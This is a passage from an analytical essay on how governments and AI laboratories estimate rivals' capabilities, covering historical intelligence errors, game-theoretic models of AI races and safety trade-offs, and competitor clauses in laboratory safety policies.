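A second analyst agrees with all of this except the rate of false alarms, which she puts at 5 per cent. On her figures, four of the 80 rivals without the capability give a demonstration, so 18 of the 22 demonstrations are genuine and her belief that the rival has the capability rises to 82 per cent. The first analyst started from the same belief and saw the same demonstration, but thinks the rival probably lacks the capability. Watching the demonstration again would not settle their disagreement, which is about what a rival without the capability could have staged.

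A rival's silence is also evidence that it lacks a capability, and that evidence is stronger if the rival is usually open. For example, an open rival with the capability might stay silent only 10 per cent of the time, while a secretive one might do so 60 per cent of the time. Without the capability, either would stay silent 70 per cent of the time.

| What the analyst sees | How likely if the rival has the capability | How likely if it does not | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
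|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration, when false alarms are common | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| A demonstration, when false alarms are rare | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Silence from an open rival | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| Silence from a secretive rival | 60% | 70% | 18% |

Silence from a secretive rival should hardly change an analyst's estimate. An analyst who treats such a rival as open will lower the estimate to 3 per cent despite having learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, and real analysts seldom have good ones, but each error below amounts to getting one of them badly wrong.

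### Plans and successes

Outsiders see successes more often than failures, partly because the rival chooses what to show. A system that works one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and its owner can release only the film of a success. If the analyst uses 65 per cent instead of 30 as the chance that an unreliable system would produce the demonstration, seeing it raises her belief that the system is reliable only from 20 to 26 per cent.

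Historians and staff colleges also filter the evidence, giving successes more attention than failures. Britain's radar network, Chain Home, is famous because it worked. France also experimented with radar between the wars, but Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, describe how French leaders could not settle on one line of development or fit radar into their military doctrine. France spread its money over several projects, and talented people left for private companies. An officer who studies only Chain Home is likely to think that radar alone produces an air defence system. Jensen and colleagues believe failures like France's outnumber the successes, and that soldiers should study both.

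Western governments made this mistake about a whole country in the 1980s. In 1981 Japan presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers, which would use many processors at once to reason from stored knowledge, and in 1982 its government began the ten-year project. Japanese companies had recently overtaken Western ones in cars and televisions, so many foreigners expected them to do the same in computing. According to *Project START*, a computing paper of the time, data-processing professionals and the world's press quickly grasped the project's strategic goals, and people came to call it "Japan's challenge".

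Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the government delegations at the project's conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. Britain set up the Alvey programme and the European Commission set up ESPRIT, both of which paid companies and universities to do research together. American companies formed the research consortium MCC. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion over ten years. One of its aims was a driverless army vehicle, which the army never fielded.

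Japan's project ended in 1992 without a commercial success. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so fast that there was little reason to buy its specialised machines. The project did train hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science, according to San José State University, which draws on a New York Times report. Japan's high-definition television system was then reaching the market after two decades of development, just as some engineers expected digital television to make it obsolete. Foreigners who extrapolated from the success of Japanese cars had left out cases like this one.

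The delegations' other conclusion, about how Japan organised research, held up better. Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, writes that European companies and universities used to have very little contact, even within one country. Afterwards his own university worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. He had admired the Japanese plan since its early drafts, so he is not a neutral source, and closer contact did not give Europe a leading computer industry. Still, the governments had copied a way of organising research that they could see working, which was a safer basis for *emulation* than a forecast.

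### Who gains from alarm

Some of the people who warned about Japan stood to gain if governments listened. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck wrote a widely read 1983 book that urged the United States to respond. Feigenbaum had also helped found companies that sold the kind of AI the Japanese were trying to build. He probably believed what he wrote, but people who would benefit from a frightening forecast have little reason to look for its weak points.

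*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accuses today's AI companies and politicians of the same thing. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that it faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. Abiri, a law professor in China, argues that companies like this story because it frees them from oversight, and that politicians like it because it is simple. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a similar complaint about AI companies that sell to the military and also help define how much risk is acceptable.

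An interested party can still be right. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which is roughly what the companies were warning about. His critique is stronger against the companies' remedy than against their estimate. All three critics want stronger rules for AI, so they too have a reason to prefer one reading of the evidence. Interests also don't always push an estimate upwards, as Anthropic's public risk report shows.

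### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts made the opposite error after 1945 and expected the first Soviet atomic bomb too late. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates gave the question to physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) sets out their forecasts. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it doubted there would be one before 1953. From July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Steury remarks that the forecasts had become more precise and less accurate.

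CIA analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would develop an atomic bomb the way the United States and its allies had. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, the agency's director admitted that it still had to project the Soviet programme from American, British and Canadian experience. But the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked. They knew for certain that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known in 1942. They could read the official American account of the Manhattan Project, and they had German uranium specialists and spies inside the American programme. The CIA office did not believe that the spies had been any help. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, estimates that they saved the Soviets a year or two.

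The analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The best ore available to the Americans was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often held 1 or 2 per cent. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little even of this low-grade ore, and Western export controls were meant to keep out the necessary equipment. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence knew nothing about.

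The office did have evidence that its figures were wrong. A chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, whereas the United States made three to five tons a year. According to Steury, that much calcium of such purity could only have had a nuclear use. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

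In June 1947 the analysts considered the calcium and decided that the Soviets didn't have the ore for such a large programme. In July an informant supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, the uranium plant near Moscow where the Germans worked. Later that year the CIA tested samples and confirmed that they were suitable for making uranium. In 1948 the agency raised its estimates of Soviet uranium and of the number of bombs the Soviets would have by 1955, but it didn't change the date it expected the first bomb.

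By the arithmetic above, evidence that would almost never appear without a large uranium programme should have outweighed a doubtful survey, but the analysts treated the survey as practically certain. A starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability by a factor based on the evidence.

Steury offers several reasons. Henry Lowenhaupt, a scientist who worked there, blamed hubris. Steury suspects that analysts trained on laboratory data were unused to reports from informants. He also notes that none of the office's roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with the Soviet bomb. Its staff spent more time on Soviet intentions and assessed them better, consistently judging that Moscow's threatening moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Later research has supported that judgment.

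### Hiding a bomb, then backdating it

Soviet leaders hid their first atomic test to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their programme. They did not know that the United States was flying aircraft with filters that caught radioactive dust. One of these flights, between Japan and Alaska on 3 September 1949, set off the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so another alert was weak evidence of a bomb on its own. American scientists therefore collected more air samples, asked the British to fly sampling missions too, tested rainwater gathered in Alaska and Washington, and had two laboratories analyse the debris separately. These measurements agreed, and they could not all have gone wrong for the same reason.

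Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Three days earlier the Office of Reports and Estimates, which had little contact with the scientists doing this work, had issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet government would not confirm the test and instead, Burr writes, tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. In less than a month it had hidden a real capability and then exaggerated how long it had had it. An outsider who assumed that the Soviets always boasted, or always concealed, would have misread one of these actions.

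Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the estimate had been off by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date his agency had given, but the most probable date was wrong by almost four years. In October, Air Force intelligence made the opposite error, judging that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, though Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951. Western opinion had similarly shifted from underestimating Japan to overestimating it after 1905, and American officials overestimated Soviet forces again in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

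### RYAN

Soviet intelligence had the reverse problem in the 1980s, when it collected a great deal of evidence for an attack that nobody was preparing. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was getting ready for a surprise nuclear strike. He ordered a worldwide search for signs of it, called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

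*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German secret police files to describe how the KGB looked for signs that the West was preparing for nuclear war. In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London office a list of twenty tasks. Officers were to find out how much blood the blood banks held, look for possible evacuation sites, and watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, as well as the heads of churches and banks. The catalogue of signs eventually grew to 292, some of them concerning the White House parking lot. The KGB created 300 positions to transmit and evaluate the reports.

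Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described a vicious circle in which officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and headquarters, alarmed by the reports, asked for more. If officers send the same alarms whether or not an attack is coming, their reports have no value as evidence, however many arrive. Three independent signs, each as informative as the drone demonstration, would raise a belief from 20 per cent to 87 per cent, but reports from three stations shouldn't raise it at all if they were sent because headquarters asked for them.

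Another fault of the catalogue was that its compilers listed what the West would do before an attack but wrote much less about how often it did the same things for other reasons. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Jones points out that several of these signs would have appeared during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. NATO flew thousands of American troops to Europe that autumn, staff put on protective suits, and officers practised a new message format for nuclear orders.

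Gordievsky was long the main witness, and he published a facsimile of only the first page of the February 1983 instructions. Other evidence has since supported him. National Security Archive (2018) published the text of Andropov's 1981 speeches to the KGB and found that fear of war had reached the Politburo and the General Staff. East German files show that officials were worried about the method by August 1984. A KGB deputy director spoke of the problem of not being deceived, and Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, wanted constant checks on whether a development was really a crisis. The evidence that the programme existed and had critics is stronger than the evidence of how often officers reported things they did not believe.

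Jones also thinks the full catalogue makes RYAN look more rational than Gordievsky's account did. For example, its watchers had identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. The KGB did not set up a dedicated RYAN division until July 1984, and East German collection began in earnest in 1985. Historians still disagree about how dangerous November 1983 was, but RYAN was still being built then, so it is less likely to have been the main source of the danger.

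The collectors' reports were only one source of the fear. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) finds that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 shaped both the RYAN programme and the sense of threat, so the men who ordered the programme already thought an attack likely. Fischer also describes real American naval and air operations close to Soviet territory, including psychological warfare missions, that were intended to unsettle Moscow. He admits that nobody knows exactly what set off the alert. A government that remembers 1941 may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a true one, but it must then give each alarm less weight. The KGB continued its monthly RYAN reports until April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

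### A doctrine made from a headline

Western readers mistook a Russian general's article about Western methods for a secret Russian plan. In February 2013 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, wrote in the *Military-Industrial Courier*, an obscure defence paper, that non-military means had often become more effective than weapons in achieving political goals. He was describing how he thought Western countries fought. Russian officials saw the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions" in former Soviet states as covert American campaigns.

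In July 2014, Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, posted a translation on his blog under the title "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War". In a passage reprinted in Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no ‘new way of war’* (2018), he says he wanted a snappy title. He warned in the text that it was not a doctrine. But Russia had seized Crimea a few months before, and readers took the article for the plan behind the operation. Newspapers and official Western military documents went on to use the phrase "Gerasimov Doctrine".

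Galeotti withdrew the label in a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, "I'm Sorry for Creating the 'Gerasimov Doctrine'" (quoted in romeosquared.eu, 2018). Gerasimov never wrote the doctrine he is best known for, according to Riddle's *Russia's Armed Forces Under Gerasimov, the Man Without a Doctrine*. Galeotti explains why the label spread in Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*. In Russian usage a *doctrine* is a formal strategy document, but to English readers the word suggested a cunning master plan. It was also comforting to blame Moscow for political troubles that had domestic causes. Russian officials complained about the phrase but gained from it, because the Kremlin wanted to look more formidable than it was.

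Galeotti was right about the article, but he also wrote in *Berlin Policy Journal* that the Kremlin was fundamentally averse to risk and showed "no signs of further territorial ambition". In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. An observer who discards one bad piece of evidence should return to their earlier belief, which was 20 per cent in the example above, not to zero.

### An early warning about faked AI

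In June 2020 Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, published "The AI That Wasn't There" in the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. She argued that a country might gain as much from appearing to have powerful AI as from having it. Rivals would spend heavily to copy or counter something that did not exist. People watching a demonstration cannot easily tell whether software or a hidden team of people is producing the results. She asked whether China was really ahead of the United States, as some feared, or had only staged its demonstrations well, and she urged governments to learn to detect fakes.

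Cummings's essay is early thinking, and much of its evidence is now out of date. It cited an image-recognition program that labelled ordinary road vehicles as a punching bag or a bobsled when they were shown at odd angles. It also said that very few military systems in active use relied on AI, and that no company had shown it could keep cars driving without a safety driver. Four months later, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. By 2026, American commanders were using Maven in a war, and AI models were breaking into simulated company networks.

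Faking a commercial model's capabilities has also become harder, since outsiders can test any model on sale. In estimates of the leading laboratories, hidden capability now causes more error than faked capability.

Her warning still applies to military systems that outsiders cannot run, such as Maven and the Lancet drone. Outsiders also cannot learn from model tests what a government intends to do with AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, Americans who assume that Beijing is already in that race are repeating the mistake CIA analysts made in 1948, when they expected the Soviets to follow the American path.

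## From an estimate to a safety decision

An American official who thinks Beijing is racing to build superhuman AI has a reason to drop rules that slow American laboratories down. Dropping them would be a *safety trade-off*, an example of the last of the four steps, acting on an estimate. Companies face the same choice on a smaller scale when they decide whether to spend another month testing a model for dangerous behaviour or put it on sale a month earlier. The extra month seems harder to justify when a rival seems close behind.

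### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a simple game. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

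Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own working AI at 1. It values a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much each team minds a rival winning. If e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the laggard has two options:

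1. It can let the leader win. The AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the laggard, which can therefore expect s(1 − e).
2. It can overtake, by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It can then expect almost s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses

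s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and apply it to the gap between the best two of any number of teams. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a broader model. They add that the laggard chooses a safety level 1 − e times the leader's. This makes their scores equal, so the leader would lose the race if it took any more care.

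### What a wrong estimate costs

Let e be 0.5. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 can win with a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If it believes it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The extra speed gains it nothing, because at a safety level of 0.8 it would still have beaten a rival that took no precautions.

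Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that are mistaken about one another, but their formula can also be applied to the opposite mistake, overestimating a lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 but believes it is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which is cautious enough for the laggard to overtake it. The risk then depends on what the laggard knows.

| True lead | Leader's estimate | What the laggard does | Winner | Chance of disaster |
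|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Chooses 0.4 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Makes no difference | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Chooses 0.1 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Sees the leader's choice and goes just below 0.7 | Laggard | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Makes the same mistake and chooses 0.4 | Laggard | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | Assumes the leader knows the truth and chooses 0.1 | Laggard | 90% |

An overconfident leader loses the race, but in two of the three cases the world is safer than if the leader had known the truth. In the first of these, even the leader does better by its own standards, because it can expect 0.35 from its rival's fairly safe AI, compared with 0.2 from its own dangerous one. The mistake makes things worse only when the laggard wrongly expects a reckless opponent. Underestimating one's lead never improves the outcome.

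This matters because estimates of real leads vary widely. Testers put the same Chinese model anywhere from two to eight months behind American ones. If precautions were proportional to a laboratory's lead, as they are below the cap in the formula, a laboratory that believed its lead was two months would take a quarter of the precautions it would take if it believed its lead was eight.

### When better information raises the risk

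The third row of the table has no mistake in it, and the risk is still 80 per cent. Accurate knowledge makes a race safer if the teams turn out to be far apart, and more dangerous if they turn out to be close. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average effect by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and skimping on safety gains little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

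| What the teams know | Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close. Both situations become rarer as skill varies more widely, but a field of weak teams becomes rare faster than a close runner-up does, which is why openness is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first column.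 Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true knowledge that does harm. They suggest that teams share more when enmity is low and skill counts for little, and keep their knowledge to themselves otherwise.

In their game the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since research involves luck, and gave the team with the lower score a chance as well. If d is the difference between the two scores, the team in front wins with probability

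1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A difference of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20. In a more decisive race each precaution a team drops buys more, so the race is usually more dangerous.

This addition changes the advice about secrecy. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important work on nuclear fission in journals as the Second World War began. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, when a bomb started to look feasible.

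Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans they had lost the missile race. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy, because a weak team gambles when it cannot see its rival. That year the Soviets also publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the Americans hurried their own satellite programme, until then a low priority. In this case the two sides were close and both could see it.

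Both cases fit the model, but neither is strong evidence for it. By 1961 the Americans had found that they had 40 of these missiles to the Soviets' 4. They had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after they had corrected the false belief. The model is also about carelessness, and building more missiles doesn't mean building them carelessly.

### What the models leave out

A team in these games may not know a rival's capability, but it always knows the correct odds. The CIA analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 did not, and neither did the investors who sold Nvidia. The games also leave out false information, such as Khrushchev's boast. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They treat what each side knows as fixed, although real states spy on each other and stage demonstrations, and they assume that everyone agrees on how decisive the race is. They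 suggest that a state that does not think small advantages matter might still cut corners because it believes its rival thinks they do.

The games also treat each side as a single decision-maker. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and politicians judge the same uncertainty differently even within one government. A hedge that one side considers reasonable may look like aggression to the other. Office politics, as much as evidence, determines which estimate reaches the person who decides on precautions.

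Models also differ on the effect of a large lead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. A state that expects to lose everything may gamble because it is far behind.

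In these games, every precaution slows the developer down, but some real precautions save time, for example by catching a fault before customers do. Real laboratories also cannot measure their safety as a number such as 0.8. The percentages therefore show whether a belief would make a developer more or less cautious, but not by how much.

### Competitors in the laboratories' safety policies

The largest laboratories have written the same logic into their own rules. Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version obliged the company to pause, regardless of what other companies did, if it could not put the right protections in place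 before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An appendix lists three promises that depend on competitors.

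| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' precautions, and to delay if necessary |
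| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The last of these is *emulation* applied to safety. The first resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, since in both a leader takes more care when it is further ahead. But in the formula, precautions decrease gradually as the lead shrinks, while this promise lapses once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

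The promise also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. Rivals keep their best models private, and a secretive rival's silence is very weak evidence that it is behind, so Anthropic could be well ahead without being able to show it. The second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor's precautions, which are even harder for outsiders to see. When the evidence is poor, as it usually is, neither promise binds the company. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, but says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

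Under the policy, models count as highly capable if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The first promise therefore now depends largely on what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

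OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies have contained similar clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would first confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's first promise depends on models that outsiders may not have seen, but they could see the release that would trigger OpenAI's clause, although they would have to test the system to judge its safeguards.

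Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its change, but it is harder to establish that competition caused it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But according to the policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so the company changed its rules because of a forecast about its competitors. It had other reasons too. It had come to think that fixed lists of required controls were too rigid, and it admits that its threshold for automated research has been hard to pin down. A company that sells models would also find a pledge to stop expensive whatever its rivals were doing.

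On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A simple race model would not predict such a pause. In the essay announcing it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices developers make. Anthropic may think its lead is large enough to let it slow down, or it may think the danger is serious enough to slow down without a lead. Because the pause covers release, it also leaves rivals with less to test. They will have to guess how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are, and a rival that guesses too high may cut its own precautions.

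### Governments and armed forces

The Manhattan Project shows how a belief about a rival can start a dangerous programme without being the reason it continues. American physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu et al., some of them stayed anxious until the first test was over. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support research on uranium, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

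Fear of a German bomb explains why the project began and grew so fast. It cannot explain why the scientists went ahead with the test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered that May. The war with Japan, the money already spent and the wish to see whether the bomb worked are likelier reasons.

American decisions about AI need the same separation. On 23 January 2025 President Trump announced an executive order on AI that Abiri cites as an example of treating safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. DeepSeek's R1 had appeared three days earlier, but the order cannot have been a response to the alarm about R1, which came the following week, when Nvidia's shares fell. The administration already disliked AI regulation. In Paris that February Vice President Vance warned that too much of it could "kill a transformative industry", an objection that would apply even if China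 had no AI industry.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race with China, but Congress did not enact the measure. In July the administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Trump was still making the argument in September 2026, when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. Companies use the race argument for purposes that have little to do with safety or defence. OpenAI, for example, has argued that restricting training on copyrighted material would damage American prospects against China. There is good evidence that people cite the race when they want fewer rules, but much less that any particular rule disappeared because of something a rival had done.

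Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China is lowering safety standards for AI in weapons and command systems. Their best argument is a comparison with the Cold War. Even while the United States was in a real nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, set out methods for deciding how much risk the public should bear from a new technology. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit equal to the risks of routine living, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI has no agreed limit.

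Starr, however, was writing about power stations, which were in no danger of being overtaken by Soviet reactors. A weapon that generals believed they needed at once would be a closer parallel, and the story of Teller's fears suggests that caution carries less weight in such cases. Armed forces may also give up proven safeguards for a new system before they have clear evidence that it works, much as Kuo thinks interwar Britain gave up its older capabilities for tanks.

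### Is racing justified?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race, but they set out the case for one more carefully than many of its supporters do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The case rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first, while rivals do not, gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate everyone else.
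3. It matters a great deal who that is.
4. Someone else is racing or is likely to.

Anyone who accepts all four will see falling behind as the greater danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters add that it is better to get the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, sooner. They also argue that a slowdown would not help safety research much, because researchers need the most advanced models both to study and, increasingly, to help do the research.

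Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the supporters' view as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if neither does. The numbers are one side's payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then reduce the 2 to 1, because supporters of racing underrate the dangers of a race between two reckless sides. This alone does not defeat the case for racing, since 1 is still better than 0. The argument against racing also requires that your choice affect your rival's. With the revised numbers, holding back is better if your racing raises the chance that the rival races by more than about 33 percentage points. For example, if a rival would certainly race against you but would race only half the time if you held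 back, you could expect 1 from racing and 1.5 from restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers means anything, so the threshold is only an illustration, but it does show that the case for racing depends mostly on the fourth assumption. Even they are uncertain whether racing would be wrong against a rival who is sure to race.

An official who wrongly believes the rival is already committed to racing will choose to race, and may bring about the race he feared. If Rendall and colleagues are right about Beijing, Washington is close to making this mistake. Commercial laboratories have better reason to believe their competitors are racing, because they can see what those competitors release.

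The second assumption is doubtful, because an AI two generations ahead may not dominate one that is only slightly worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might need something like level 30 against level 15. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can distil a model through its public interface, steal its parameters or sabotage the data centre that runs it. They concede that AI that speeds up AI research might open a large gap quickly.

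Abiri argues that leads are too brief to justify giving up safeguards for them, and that deregulation may not even speed up development. The second point is weaker, because much of the research on whether rules help innovation concerns environmental regulation, and what held for car makers may not hold for AI laboratories. The point about short leads has two opposite effects in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A smaller lead makes each team more reckless, but if losing the race does little harm, then e, which measures that harm, is also lower. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 when e is 0.5, and full safety when e is 0.1. Much of the disagreement about racing is about the size of e, and a government will cut precautions if it exaggerates either its rival's progress or the harm of coming second.

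Supporters of racing reply that only a leader has room to be careful. The model partly supports them, since a bigger lead allows more safety, but it matters how the leader gets it. Slowing the rival, for instance by restricting its access to chips, widens the gap without reducing safety, while a team that gains ground by dropping its own precautions gives up the safety that the lead was supposed to allow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related objection to the idea that safety research will keep up. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is also finding out whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if someone is willing to stop.

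An AI race would be dangerous even if the models were safe. The side that expects to lose might launch a preventive attack, and nuclear deterrence might erode. A government that believed, even wrongly, that an adversary's AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers might put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

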